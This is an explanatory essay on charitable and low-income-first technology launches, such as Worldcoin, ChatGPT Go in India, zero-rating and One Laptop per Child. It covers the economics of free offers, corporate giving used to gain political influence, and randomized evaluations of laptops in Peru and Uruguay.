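# Charitable and low-income-first launches as a route to public acceptance of powerful technology

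## What is a charitable or low-income-first launch?

A charitable launch is an early release of a technology that its supplier presents as a gift or public service, whatever the motive. A low-income-first launch is an early release aimed at poor people or poor countries, free or at a low price. Many launches are both. Laptops, mobile internet services, delivery drones and AI chatbots have all reached some of their early users this way. Supporters see these launches as help for people whom markets usually serve late, while critics see them as a way to make a contested technology look harmless or to occupy a market before rivals arrive.

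Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency company that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to found, is an example. Its recruits took a silver sphere called the Orb to shopping malls, universities and villages. They offered people a voucher for $20 worth of a currency that did not yet exist if they let the Orb scan their irises. Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News reported in April 2022 that the company had stored almost half a million scans. It had worked in Germany and Norway, but one focus was low-income countries in Asia and Africa. The founders spoke of lifting billions of people out of poverty through a universal basic income, and the company said it chose countries that would represent the whole world. When the currency was released in July 2023, Americans could not claim it because of regulatory concerns, according to Fortune (2023). The American launch came on April 30, 2025 (Weiss, 2025).

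Deployment sequencing means choosing which users, places and uses get a technology first. Almost every supplier has to choose, because stock, money and official permission are limited at the start. A supplier may start with poor people for reasons that have little to do with poverty, such as a stricter regulator at home. It may also charge them a commercial price. Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription to its chatbot, only in India at 399 rupees a month, then extended it to 89 countries before making it free in India for a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described the free year as a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people. Governments are still writing their rules for AI, so such early releases could affect what people come to rely on and what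 officials will allow.

Poor people usually get new technology last, so an early launch among them may be a real gain even if the supplier profits from it. The Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2016) on free mobile access noted that mobile internet service covered at least 70% of the world's population, but only 45% used the internet. Besides coverage, people needed to be able to afford the service and find something useful online. The brief also noted that most of the people arguing about free access were already online, while the unconnected had little voice in the debate. Critics with good connections lose nothing themselves when they reject a limited free service on behalf of people without internet access.

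### Four forms of launch

In an outright gift, the supplier charges the recipient nothing. The recipient may still give something up, as Worldcoin's users gave their iris scans, and the gift may have a competitive purpose. In the early 2000s, Microsoft ran a fund for large sales to schools and governments, "especially in emerging markets", that it might otherwise lose to Linux, a free operating system. CRN's *Microsoft Offers OS Discounts To Battle Linux* described deep discounts from this fund and, as a last resort, free software.

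A token price is far below what other buyers pay or what the product costs to supply. It is often penetration pricing, which means charging little or nothing at first to gain users who may pay later. But a low price can also be permanent if the product is designed to be cheap to build. One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit, aimed to do this with an inexpensive laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries, which it wanted governments to buy.

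Zero-rating lets mobile customers use certain sites or apps without paying for the data. Wikipedia Zero did this for Wikipedia alone, in 64 countries and with 82 mobile operators by the Internet Society's count, while Facebook's Free Basics offered a selection of services. Because customers still pay for data on the rest of the internet, zero-rating conflicts with network neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all sites and apps alike.

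A humanitarian pilot limits the use of a technology rather than its price. For example, a health ministry might hire a drone company to fly blood to rural clinics years before anyone lets the same aircraft deliver groceries. The patients pay nothing and may never see the drone. The company doesn't have to lose money, since a donor or the ministry may cover its full costs.

These forms can overlap or follow one another. For example, a supplier may give a product to schools, sell it to pupils' parents at a token price, and cite both when asking a regulator for wider permission.

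### Benefit, acceptance and capture

Supporters and critics of such launches often conflate three claims: that the launch benefits its recipients, that it raises public acceptance of the technology, and that it captures a market. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

A charitable launch can benefit its recipients and have no other effect. Suppose a charity gives solar lamps to a village. Families spend less on kerosene, and children read in the evening. Nobody objected to solar lamps before, so no opinions change, and when a lamp breaks, the family buys the cheapest replacement.

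Now suppose a company flies vaccines by drone to an island that a reliable ferry already serves. The islanders are no healthier than before. But the flights attract television coverage, the aviation authority stops fearing drones and lets every operator fly them, and a rival with cheaper aircraft wins all the contracts. Public acceptance has risen, but patients have not benefited and the company has not gained a market.

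In a third country, a software company gives hospitals a free system for patient records. Nurses find it slower than paper, and patients distrust it. After three years, all the records are in a format that only this company's software can read, and the hospitals start paying because moving the records would be too difficult. The company has captured the market even though nurses and patients still dislike the product.

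Market capture here means gaining a position that rivals cannot easily challenge because users, data or standards depend on one supplier. The hospitals face a switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, time, data or skill by changing supplier. Capture can also come from a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app that all of one's relatives use is hard to leave even without a switching cost. A large share of users does not by itself show capture, since a product that people can easily drop may lose its lead as quickly as it gained it.

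Public acceptance is the willingness of citizens, officials and regulators to let a technology be used. It differs from individual use, as Worldcoin's launch in Kenya illustrates. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research center at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week of the launch for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings. On May 5, 2025, the High Court held that the company's data collection was unlawful. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, the judge ordered the company to delete the data and regarded consent obtained with cryptocurrency as invalid, so the payment that produced the high uptake was also one of the court's grounds for objecting.

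Acceptance may also grow without any decision, through normalization, in which people come to treat a once-questioned technology as ordinary. Objectors may get used to it or give up, leaving a country with a technology that no one approved.

### Intention and effect

A supplier's intentions for a launch are not good evidence of its effects, and vice versa. A company may aim at capture and fail, and a charity with no commercial plans may leave a country's schools dependent on one manufacturer. Motives are also often mixed, and a person can sincerely hold more than one. Alex Blania, Worldcoin's chief executive, denied that its purpose was to harvest iris scans, and told BuzzFeed News that the scanner was the only way to stop people from claiming more than their share. He also expected the company to make money as the currency spread and its price rose.

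Internal documents are the most direct evidence of intention, because they are usually not meant for the public. In its contract with scanner operators, Worldcoin told them to think of themselves as product testers, while in its standard letter to local authorities it called the work a "social project". Such documents need careful reading, however. The Microsoft fund became notorious for a sentence in a 2002 memo by Orlando Ayala, a senior sales executive: "Under NO circumstances lose against Linux." Microsoft protested that the press had cut the sentence short, and that it went on "before ensuring we have used this program actively and in a smart way". Techrights (2009), a site hostile to Microsoft, reproduced this reply from a court exhibit. The full wording is milder because it allows for defeat, but it still describes a fund for beating a competitor. Microsoft hardly denied this, and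 its spokesman called the program a lawful response to a rival's price cuts. Neither version of the sentence shows whether the discounts worked.

Contract terms are more useful in one respect, because they bind the parties regardless of their private hopes. The Internet Society proposed checking whether a zero-rated service admits outside content on equal terms, works with any mobile operator, ends after a set time, makes clear to users what it covers, and complies with national competition and consumer protection rules. It thought a short time limit could make up for other faults, such as an exclusive deal with one operator. That holds if the offer simply stops, but a time limit is less reassuring if the free period becomes a paid one by default. ChatGPT Go in India, for example, renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro,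 Perplexity Pro* (2026).

Evidence of effects has to come from what happened afterwards, and each claim needs its own kind:

- For benefit, researchers need outcomes such as test scores, income or health, compared with those of similar people who did not get the technology. Counts of devices or accounts show only that people received something.
- For acceptance, they need surveys that ask the same questions before and after the launch and include people who do not use the product. Laws, licenses and court rulings also count, especially where officials gave their reasons.
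- For capture, they need usage data from after the offer ended: how many people stayed, how many paid, and how many tried a rival or could have moved to one cheaply.

Suppliers hold most of the usage data. The Internet Society urged companies with zero-rated services to publish their results for this reason.

### How researchers measure an effect

The effect of a launch is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to find a stand-in for it.

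A randomized trial creates a comparison group by chance. Suppose 200 schools want free tablets and a donor can supply 100. If the donor picks the schools, it may favor those with steady electricity and energetic head teachers, whose pupils would have done well anyway. A lottery removes this bias. The 100 winners and 100 losers will be alike on average, even in ways researchers can't measure, so if their test scores later differ by more than luck could explain, the tablets must be the cause. *Why Randomize?*, from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in these trials, contrasts them with other methods, which rely on untestable assumptions about the two groups.

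J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* describes a trial in Indonesia, where in 2012 poor households were getting only about a third of the subsidized rice due to them. Researchers randomly assigned villages to receive one of two versions of an identification card explaining the entitlement, or no card. If local officials had chosen instead, corrupt ones might have kept the cards out, and the cards would have looked more effective than they were because only well-run villages had them. Cards that also gave the official price got households more rice but did not lower what they paid.

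Trials can still mislead. If a trial includes too few schools, a real effect may be impossible to tell from chance, so "no significant effect" does not always mean no effect. A trial can also understate the gain if benefits spill over. For example, children with tablets may share them with cousins in the losing schools, so both groups improve.

Education researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), because tests use different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. For five pupils who score 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65, the average is 50, the squared distances are 225, 25, 0, 25 and 225, their average is 100, and the standard deviation is 10. A program that raises scores by 2 points on this test has an effect of 0.2 SD. In a large group with a bell-shaped spread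 of scores, that would move a pupil from the middle to above about 58% of the original group.

Often there was no lottery, because a company or ministry had already decided where to begin. Researchers may then use a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in places that got a program against the change in places that had not. Suppose a free mobile service starts in some districts only, and surveys find these shares of people online:

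| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the free service | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Districts without it | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

Internet use rose by 15 percentage points where the service was available and by 8 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect is (25 − 10) − (20 − 12) = 7 percentage points. This is the standard layout, used for example in *Difference in differences I Theory* (2025), a training deck from the American Institutes for Research. In similar training material, the World Bank cites an estimate, made by this method, that closing schools for three weeks set pupils back by about two months of learning.

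The calculation is simple, but it assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program, even if they started at different levels. If the mobile operator launched its free service where it was also building new towers, the assumption fails, and the towers account for part of the 7 points. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. This helps, but it can't show what would have happened later without the program. A World Bank blog post discusses a dispute among economists over a 2015 study of whether an MTV series about teenage mothers had affected teenage pregnancies.

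Both methods work best when there are many schools, villages or districts to compare, so they are well suited to testing the claim about benefit. Public acceptance and market capture often depend on events that happen once in a whole country, such as a new law or a national contract, and J-PAL points out that randomization is impossible when the sample is a single country. A trial can establish whether free tablets improved children's reading, but to find out whether they also made the education ministry more favorable to the manufacturer, researchers have to rely on surveys, official records and comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

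## Why would a firm start where people can pay least?

A firm can benefit from giving a new product to poor people first, even though they have little money to spend on it. The product may be cheap to supply, some recipients may buy it later, and the launch may bring data, experience or the favor of officials. A supplier may also expect nothing in return.

### What a free year has to earn

Suppose a company charges $2.50 a month for an app that costs it $0.50 per user per month to run. It offers everyone in a poor country a free year, which costs it $6 per user. Someone who then starts paying brings in a margin of $2 a month, or $48 over 24 months. The company breaks even if one free user in eight converts, because $6 is 12.5% of $48. The general rule is:

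break-even conversion = (cost of the free period − other value from each free user) ÷ (monthly margin × months paid)

The figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Break-even conversion |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Paying users stay 12 months instead of 24 | 25% |
| 5% of paying users leave each month, and the rest stay for 24 months | 21% |
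| Incomes and the price grow by 7% a year | 11% |
| Data from each free user are worth $0.10 a month | 10% |
| 5% of users would have subscribed without the free year | 17.5% |
| The company discounts future money at 20% a year | 16% |
| Service costs $1.50 a month instead of $0.50 | 75% |

Halving the time that customers stay doubles the conversion rate the company needs. Income growth helps much less within three years, since even at 7% a year incomes take about a decade to double. A company that counts on its recipients becoming richer has to keep them for a long time while rivals try to win them over.

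A higher cost of service makes the free offer more expensive and reduces the later margin on paying users. If service costs more than about $1.67 a month, subscriptions can't cover the cost of the free offer even if every user converts. The same is true if paying users leave in less than three months. If data from each free user are worth $0.50 a month, the free offer pays for itself even if no one converts.

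In a poor country, few free users may be able to afford $2.50 a month. If only 5% convert, the company recovers $2.40 of the $6 it spent on each user. With a million users, it needs $3.6 million from something other than subscriptions.

### Customers who find it costly to leave

Switching costs can make a low opening price profitable, because they keep customers paying later. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) begins with a simple model in which two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. Once the customer has bought from one company, moving to the other costs s. In the second period the supplier can charge its own cost plus s, because at that price the customer gains nothing by leaving. Both companies foresee this profit and compete for it in the first period, which pushes the opening price down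 to cost minus s.

For example, suppose it costs a firm $5 to serve a customer in each of two periods, and it costs the customer $3 to switch firms. The customer pays $2 in the first period and $8 in the second. If switching costs $5 instead, the first period is free and the second costs $10. Either way the customer pays $10 in total, the same as in a market without switching costs, even if they don't look ahead. A free launch can therefore be a normal result of competition, and Farrell and Klemperer see nothing predatory in the model's below-cost price.

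They doubt, however, that real markets work so well. Companies usually keep some of the later profit instead of spending it all on better opening offers, and they compete less hard for one another's existing customers. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Low prices followed by high ones also distort what people buy. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a cheap printer that needs expensive ink, which leads people to buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. The timing could be even worse for a poor family that can afford $2 but not $8, because it loses the service just when it has learned to rely on it.

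A switching cost may come from a loyalty discount or little more than habit. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate of $3.43 for changing brands of breakfast cereal, more than the price of any of the brands. Another estimate, for moving a Norwegian bank loan, was about 4% of the loan's value. Farrell and Klemperer warn that such studies treat consumers as shortsighted, so the exact numbers should be read with caution.

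The theory also suggests why a company might look for early users in poor countries. Many people there are choosing their first product of a given kind, and they are easier to win than a rival's customers. According to the survey, prices should be lower in faster-growing markets, where future customers are worth more. A company that must charge everyone the same price also loses revenue from its existing customers whenever it cuts the price to attract new ones. Limiting the offer to one country avoids most of this loss.

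A company values future customers less when interest rates are high or it is short of cash. Farrell and Klemperer cite research finding that, in recessions, the American supermarket chains with the worst finances raised their prices relative to the others. A long free offer is therefore easiest for a rich company or one with patient investors. It also makes more sense for a company that has rivals or expects them soon. A monopolist has less reason to spend money on winning customers' loyalty, because they have nowhere else to go.

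Switching costs alone may not protect a market leader for long. If the leader can't charge existing and new customers different prices, it tends to keep its price high to profit from existing ones. A small rival can then win the new customers, so large market shares tend to fall. In a country where millions of young people buy their first phone each year, an early lead could shrink quickly.

### Early users and the people who follow them

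Network effects are harder for a small rival to overcome, because newcomers also want to be where the existing users are. Suppose app A is worth $3 a month to someone who uses it alone and app B is worth $2, and each friend on the same app adds $0.50. If three friends took B because it was free, B is worth $3.50 to a fourth friend, while A is worth $3. If both apps now charge the same price, the fourth friend joins B, even though A is the better product.

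Economists call this process tipping. The network that people expect to win attracts more users and therefore wins. The effect may also be indirect, as when farmers with the same kind of phone benefit from its popularity without calling one another, because more people will write software for it. In both cases the earliest users have more influence on the outcome than everyone who comes later. Winning them is worth a low price or a gift, even if they never pay, because the company can earn its money from people who join afterwards. With switching costs alone, the company has to recover the discount by later charging a higher price to the same people who received it.

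The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an early choice that lasted. The economist Paul David argued that the later Dvorak layout was better but could not displace it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the facts of this case, and Liebowitz also questioned how much network effects matter in general. Klemperer thinks this broader doubt is probably a minority view. He adds that even if Dvorak was no better, early typists had little reason to wait in case something better appeared, so the market was never a proper test of whether waiting was worthwhile.

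Low opening prices can correct this bias as well as exploit it. A company whose product will be better in five years can subsidize early users now so that the market doesn't settle on an inferior rival. An open product such as Linux has no single owner with an incentive to pay for such subsidies, whereas Microsoft could afford a discount fund to compete with it. Which product wins therefore depends partly on who can finance the early subsidies.

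Network effects also have geographical limits. A free messaging service that spreads across Malawi becomes more useful to Malawians, but little more useful to an office in Paris that has no contacts there. A company may sign up everyone in a poor country and still have to compete from scratch in a rich one.

### Learning from use

Free users can show a company where its product fails, such as in heat and dust, on old phones, or in languages its engineers don't speak. But each extra user usually teaches the company less. After 10,000 people have used an app in the same language on similar phones, the next million will reveal few new faults. Learning can therefore justify a pilot more easily than a free year for a whole country. The exception is a product that needs data about each individual or about many rare conditions.

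A company can also learn how to make and sell things cheaply. Prahalad and Hart (2002), in *The Fortune at the Bottom of the Pyramid*, called countries without modern infrastructure an "ideal testing ground" for environmentally sustainable products that could later spread worldwide. Their best example of learning was Hindustan Lever, Unilever's Indian subsidiary. It had long sold mainly to the better-off, and it dismissed Nirma, a local company that sold cheap detergent to poor villagers. In 1995, after Nirma had grown rapidly, Hindustan Lever launched its own cheap detergent, Wheel. It reduced the oil in it for people who washed their clothes in rivers, made it in many small plants and sold it through village shops. Unilever then used the same methods, with a different brand, to reach poor customers in Brazil.

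### The "bottom of the pyramid" debate

The business professors Prahalad and Hart argued more broadly that the world's poorest 4 billion or so people formed a market worth trillions of dollars. These people lived on less than $1,500 a year, adjusted for local prices, and multinational companies had mostly ignored them. A company could profit by accepting low margins on very large sales, and its customers would gain too, because the poor often paid high prices for bad service. Moneylenders in Mumbai, for example, charged up to 20% a day, while a bank could charge far less and still make money.

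By 2002, Nirma and Hindustan Lever each had 38% of the Indian detergent market. Hindustan Lever's profits grew by 25% a year between 1995 and 2000, though this figure covers the whole company, not just Wheel. The story also suggests a defensive reason to serve the poor, since a local rival that starts with them may grow large enough to threaten a multinational.

"The Fortune at the Bottom of the Pyramid" argued for selling to poor customers at a profit rather than giving products away. In his later book of the same title, Prahalad wrote that the idea was "not about philanthropy". He thought charitable projects could contribute a great deal but were unlikely to become part of a company's main business. If he was right, managers can easily end a charitable launch when money is short, a weakness that a profitable launch lacks.

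Aneel Karnani, a colleague of Prahalad's at the University of Michigan, thought the fortune was mostly illusory. According to Emergic's *Bottom of Pyramid Mirage?* (2006), a blog post on Karnani's argument, supporters put the potential market at $13 trillion after adjusting for local prices. Karnani put it at $1.2 trillion on the same basis and only $0.3 trillion at market exchange rates. Market exchange rates are often the relevant measure for a technology company, because a rupee may buy a lot of rice in India but doesn't buy more imported chips or foreign computing power there than elsewhere.

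Karnani also doubted that selling to poor people would make them less poor. *Mirage at the Bottom of the Pyramid* (Karnani, 2006) argued that only higher real incomes can do this, so companies should think of the poor as producers rather than consumers. *The Bottom of the Pyramid Strategy for Reducing Poverty*, a paper Karnani wrote for the United Nations, added that the proposition gives too little weight to the role of the state.

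The two sides disagree less about incomes than they appear to. Real income depends on prices as well as wages, so replacing an expensive loan with a cheap one raises a family's real income. A new product that only adds to the family's spending does not, though the family may enjoy it. Prahalad and Hart had also called for raising what poor people earn, and the 2010 edition of Prahalad's book included a study of Jaipur Rugs, which connects weavers in rural India to foreign buyers.

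It is harder to tell whether the strategy usually works. CBS News' *Why the World's Poorest People Are Its Strongest Market*, written almost nine years after the original article, concluded that it can work if companies conceive and execute it well. That condition makes the claim hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on poor execution. The early evidence was also thin. *Bottom of the Pyramid and Beyond* (Mahajan, 2013), an interview with Hart, reports that journals did not publish the article for nearly four years because it had too few examples of successful multinationals. Studies that look only at selected successes can show that profit is possible, but they cannot show how often companies fail.

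Karnani gave another reason companies go to poor countries. In the IBSCDC interview *Aneel Karnani on Bottom of the Pyramid*, he said the real opportunity was the growing middle class in places such as China and India. A free offer across such a country reaches both the poor and the middle class. Its advertising may show farmers and village schools, while office workers in the cities buy nearly all the later subscriptions.

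### Officials and nonprofits

The company with a million free users was $3.6 million short. Suppose it also needs a license that would bring it $100 million in profit. The launch makes up the shortfall if it raises the chance of getting the license by 3.6 percentage points. Nobody could detect such a small change by studying a single decision.

A launch could have this effect because users may protest if a regulator threatens a service they rely on, politicians may want credit for bringing it, and nonprofits that receive support may speak up for the company. The best statistical evidence that corporate gifts follow political interests concerns grants of money in the United States.

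Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied 324 foundations linked to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. They used lobbying reports to find the issues that mattered most to each company, and committee lists to see which members of the House of Representatives dealt with them. They followed each foundation's grants to the same district over time. Grants rose when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company, which should not happen if the company gives only for charitable reasons. Donations from the company's political action committee, which gives money to election campaigns, rose too. When a representative left Congress, both kinds of giving to the district fell, then recovered as the successor gained rank.

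The comparison with campaign money also gives an estimate of how much corporate charity is political. In the strictest version of the analysis, a 1% increase in the relevant issues that a representative covered went with about 0.64% more PAC money and 0.04% more charity. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all PAC money is political and that a committee seat increases the political usefulness of both kinds of giving equally, which makes the political share of corporate charity 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3%. For all American corporate giving in 2014, that is about $1.13 billion, 2.5 times what PACs gave in a year. The researchers call the second assumption very strong. If a seat raises the usefulness of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the share doubles to 12.6%. They could not measure what the companies got in return.

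A companion study came closer to this. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined the public comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. They found three patterns:

- After a recent grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely than usual to comment on the same rule as its donor, or 46% with stricter controls. Such pairings were rare to begin with: in a given year, only 0.175% of possible pairs commented on the same rule.
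- The comments of donor and nonprofit were also more alike than usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This is a small difference, and the statistical evidence for it is weak.
- When a recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion was closer to the donor's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the donor 33% more often.

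Donors may be buying nonprofits' opinions. The study cites a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began calling the evidence "unclear". Another, more innocent interpretation is that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them and help those nonprofits be heard. Even then, a regulator who doesn't know about the money may mistakenly think the nonprofit is independent of the company.

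The timing suggests that the grants had some influence, since grants made after the comments did not show the same pattern. Lobbying spending did not explain the agencies' response. But Bertrand and colleagues could not observe every contact between companies and officials, and they measured the agencies' discussion of the rules rather than the rules themselves.

A free product in a poor country is different from a cash grant in Ohio, so these percentages don't apply to such launches. The studies still give reason to ask which officials gain from a launch and which nonprofits the company pays. The launch is usually public, but payments to the organizations that praise it may not be.

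### Altruism, staff and cheap copies

The 6.3% estimate also means that the study found no sign of political motives in most corporate giving. Bertrand and colleagues list several other reasons companies give, which the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had described. Good works can attract customers and employees who care about them. Investors, staff or customers may accept lower returns, lower wages or higher prices so that the company gives on their behalf. Managers may also spend shareholders' money on causes they like, perhaps out of sincere altruism.

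Staff motivation could be worth a lot in an industry that competes for engineers. If replacing an engineer costs $100,000, a launch that persuades 36 to stay makes up the $3.6 million in the example. Prahalad and Hart argued that companies stayed away from the poor partly because they wrongly believed that humanitarian challenges don't excite managers.

The simplest explanation may be that marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user, is low. A software company can often supply another copy for almost nothing, and it loses no sale if the recipient could never have paid. If the app in the example cost $0.05 a month to run, the free year would cost $0.60 per user, and only about 1% of users would have to become paying subscribers. An employee who just wanted to help could get such a project approved without much of a business case. But low cost doesn't explain restrictive terms. A company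 that gives only because giving costs it little has no obvious need for an exclusive contract, or for a free year that turns into a paid subscription unless the user cancels.

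## What did One Laptop per Child achieve, and who gained the market?

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) was a nonprofit that sold its laptop, the XO, to governments, which gave it to schoolchildren. It had no shareholders to repay and no more expensive product to sell its users later, so trials of the XO can test whether a charitable launch benefits its recipients, but not whether a company can win customers with one. The evidence on corporate strategy comes from OLPC's rivals, mainly Intel and Microsoft, which responded with cheap and donated products.

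Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child (OLPC) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. The laptop was to cost $100, and he estimated that up to 150 million a year could ship by the end of 2007. *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2009 article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares these plans with the results. The manufacturer, Quanta, began production in December 2007 and had made 370,500 laptops by the third quarter of 2008. The price was $199, and governments also had to pay for deployment, repairs and teacher training. OLPC at first accepted only orders for a million or more. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each made commitments on that scale but never placed the orders, and OLPC eventually dropped the minimum. It also invited Americans to buy two laptops for $399 and give one to a child in a poor country. The first campaign sold about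 167,000 laptops, and the second, a year later, sold only 12,500.

OLPC did better in Latin America. By early 2012 it had distributed more than two million laptops in 36 countries, according to Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*. Peru took 902,000 and Uruguay 585,000. Children got the laptops free, but their governments paid about $200 for each. That was nearly half of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year, and the money could have gone to teachers or books instead. India's education ministry gave this kind of trade-off as its main reason for not joining.

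The XO suited rural schools well because it had a sealed case, used little power and had a screen that children could read in bright sunlight. It ran on Linux, with Sugar, an interface that OLPC had designed for children. Negroponte expected children to teach themselves and one another. "It's not about training teachers," he told a conference in 2007. "It's about leveraging the children themselves."

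### Fifteen months in Peru

Cristia and colleagues ran the first large randomized trial of the program, in 319 small public schools in poor parts of rural Peru. A lottery assigned 209 schools to receive laptops in 2009 and 110 to a comparison group. After about 15 months, the program schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the program had used a computer at school and 42% at home, compared with 26% and 4% in the comparison group.

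Their scores in math and language were no better. The estimated effect on the average of the two was 0.003 SD, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.055, so a true gain of more than about 0.11 SD is unlikely. Even a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to only about the 54th percentile. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out the kind of transformation OLPC had hoped for. The journal version, *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), covers 318 schools and also reports no effect on these scores.

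The researchers also gave three tests of general mental skills: completing visual patterns, writing as many words as possible that begin with one letter, and quickly matching symbols to numbers. Pupils with laptops did better on all three by 0.09 to 0.13 SD, a gain that the researchers estimated would normally take about five months. But only the pattern test result came close to statistical significance. In about 40% of schools, the testers also allowed too much time for one or both of the other tests, although this happened equally often in both groups.

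Pupils with laptops did not attend school more often or spend more time on homework. They did not read more either, even though each XO held about 200 e-books and only 26% of children in the comparison group had more than five books at home. Pupils with laptops reported having read an average of three books on the device since they got it.

The XOs recorded their last four sessions, so the researchers did not have to rely only on what children told them. Almost half of the pupils had started at least four sessions in the previous week, while 15% had started none. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes on average and usually took place during school hours. Standard programs such as the word processor and browser made up about 45% of the applications pupils opened, games 18%, music 14% and programming 5%. Children used the laptops a good deal, but mostly for activities that had little to do with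 the math and language tests.

### Ten years in 531 schools

Teachers may need more than 15 months to learn to teach with laptops, and changes in children's habits may take years to affect their education. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore used ten years of records from 531 other rural schools in Peru. A lottery had assigned 296 of them to the program and 235 to the comparison group.

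The gap in laptop access between the program and comparison schools narrowed over time. From 2011 the government sent some XOs to the comparison schools, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019, and from 2014 the program schools had fewer working machines as laptops broke or disappeared. The narrower gap could have hidden a benefit, but a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), reports that the findings also hold for older pupils and earlier years, when the gap was wider.

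They judged the schools by national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016. Their working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), rules out gains of more than 0.05 SD in math and 0.03 SD in reading, with 95% confidence. Scores showed no upward trend as teachers gained experience. Because second graders had used the laptops for only two years, the researchers also followed individual children into secondary school. In eighth grade, the estimated effects were 0.03 SD in math and −0.01 SD in reading, neither distinguishable from zero. They could match only 48% of second graders to an eighth-grade result, but the laptops did not affect who was missing.

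The effects on progress through school looked slightly worse. In the table, negative numbers mean that pupils in the program schools did worse, and points are percentage points.

| Outcome | 2024 working paper | 2026 summary of the published article |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up a grade at the end of the year | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| Completed primary school on time | −2.2 points | −2.1 points, but the true effect may be zero |
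| Applied to university on time | −2.3 points | −2.2 points, but the true effect may be zero |
| Completed primary school eventually | No effect | No effect |
| Enrolled in university | No significant effect | No effect |

The estimates barely changed between versions, but the researchers became more cautious about them. The working paper's abstract reported lower on-time completion of primary and secondary school, while the published article's abstract reports no significant effects on completion and only "some evidence" of slower grade progression.

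The milder wording is more accurate because the researchers examined many outcomes, and some are bound to look significant by chance. To account for this, they calculated a q-value for each result. It was 0.134 for on-time completion, so about 13% of the results at least this strong would be expected to be false positives. The effect on moving up a grade is also uncertain. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by members of the team, describes it as barely significant even at the looser 10% level after correcting for multiple tests.

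If the effect is real, it raised the number of children who failed to move up a grade each year from about 13 in every hundred to about 14. Teachers in Peru decide who repeats a grade, so their judgment of a child's effort may have mattered even where exam scores did not change. Only 6% of pupils in these schools went on to any higher education, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a difference in university attendance.

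### Skilled on one machine

The clearest benefit was skill in using the XO. In November 2013, after four years of the program, the researchers surveyed and tested fifth and sixth graders in 70 program schools and 70 comparison schools. In the working paper, pupils in the program scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on XO tasks, enough to move a child from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it. The gain on ordinary PCs was 0.17 standard deviations, which might be due to chance, and internet skills did not improve.

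Few of these schools had an internet connection, so it is unsurprising that pupils' internet skills did not improve. Pupils may also have learned conventions that did not apply to other computers. Sugar replaced files and folders with a journal of the child's recent activities, so a pupil who could find last week's drawing on an XO might still not know how to find a file on a Windows PC.

A trial in Lima, where children had better access to other computers, had similar results. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015), in *One Laptop per Child at Home*, provided about 1,000 XOs for primary pupils to use at home. According to Yanguas (2020), in *Technology and Educational Choices*, the children became better at using the XO but not Windows, and teachers reported that the pupils made less effort at school. In a follow-up, Malamud and colleagues gave families free internet access, which improved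 children's computer and internet skills but again not their math or reading.

A company could profit from such a narrow skill if it also sold a machine like the XO to adults, because children trained on the XO would later find it harder to switch to a competitor's machine. OLPC had no adult product, so the training brought it no later sales.

The rural survey also cast doubt on the earlier hint of better general mental skills. In 2013, pupils in the program wrote somewhat more words on one test, but they did not do clearly better on the pattern test, the symbol test, or all three combined.

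### Uruguay's national program

Uruguay's Plan Ceibal gave an XO to every pupil in the country's public primary schools between 2007 and 2009. Unlike most of the Peruvian schools in the trials, these schools also got internet access. Because the program soon covered the whole country, *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning* compares pupils who got laptops at different times. The provinces received them first and the capital, Montevideo, last. When pupils took a national test in October 2009, some had owned a laptop for almost two years and others for less than a month. Scores for the same children from 2006 made a difference-in-differences comparison possible.

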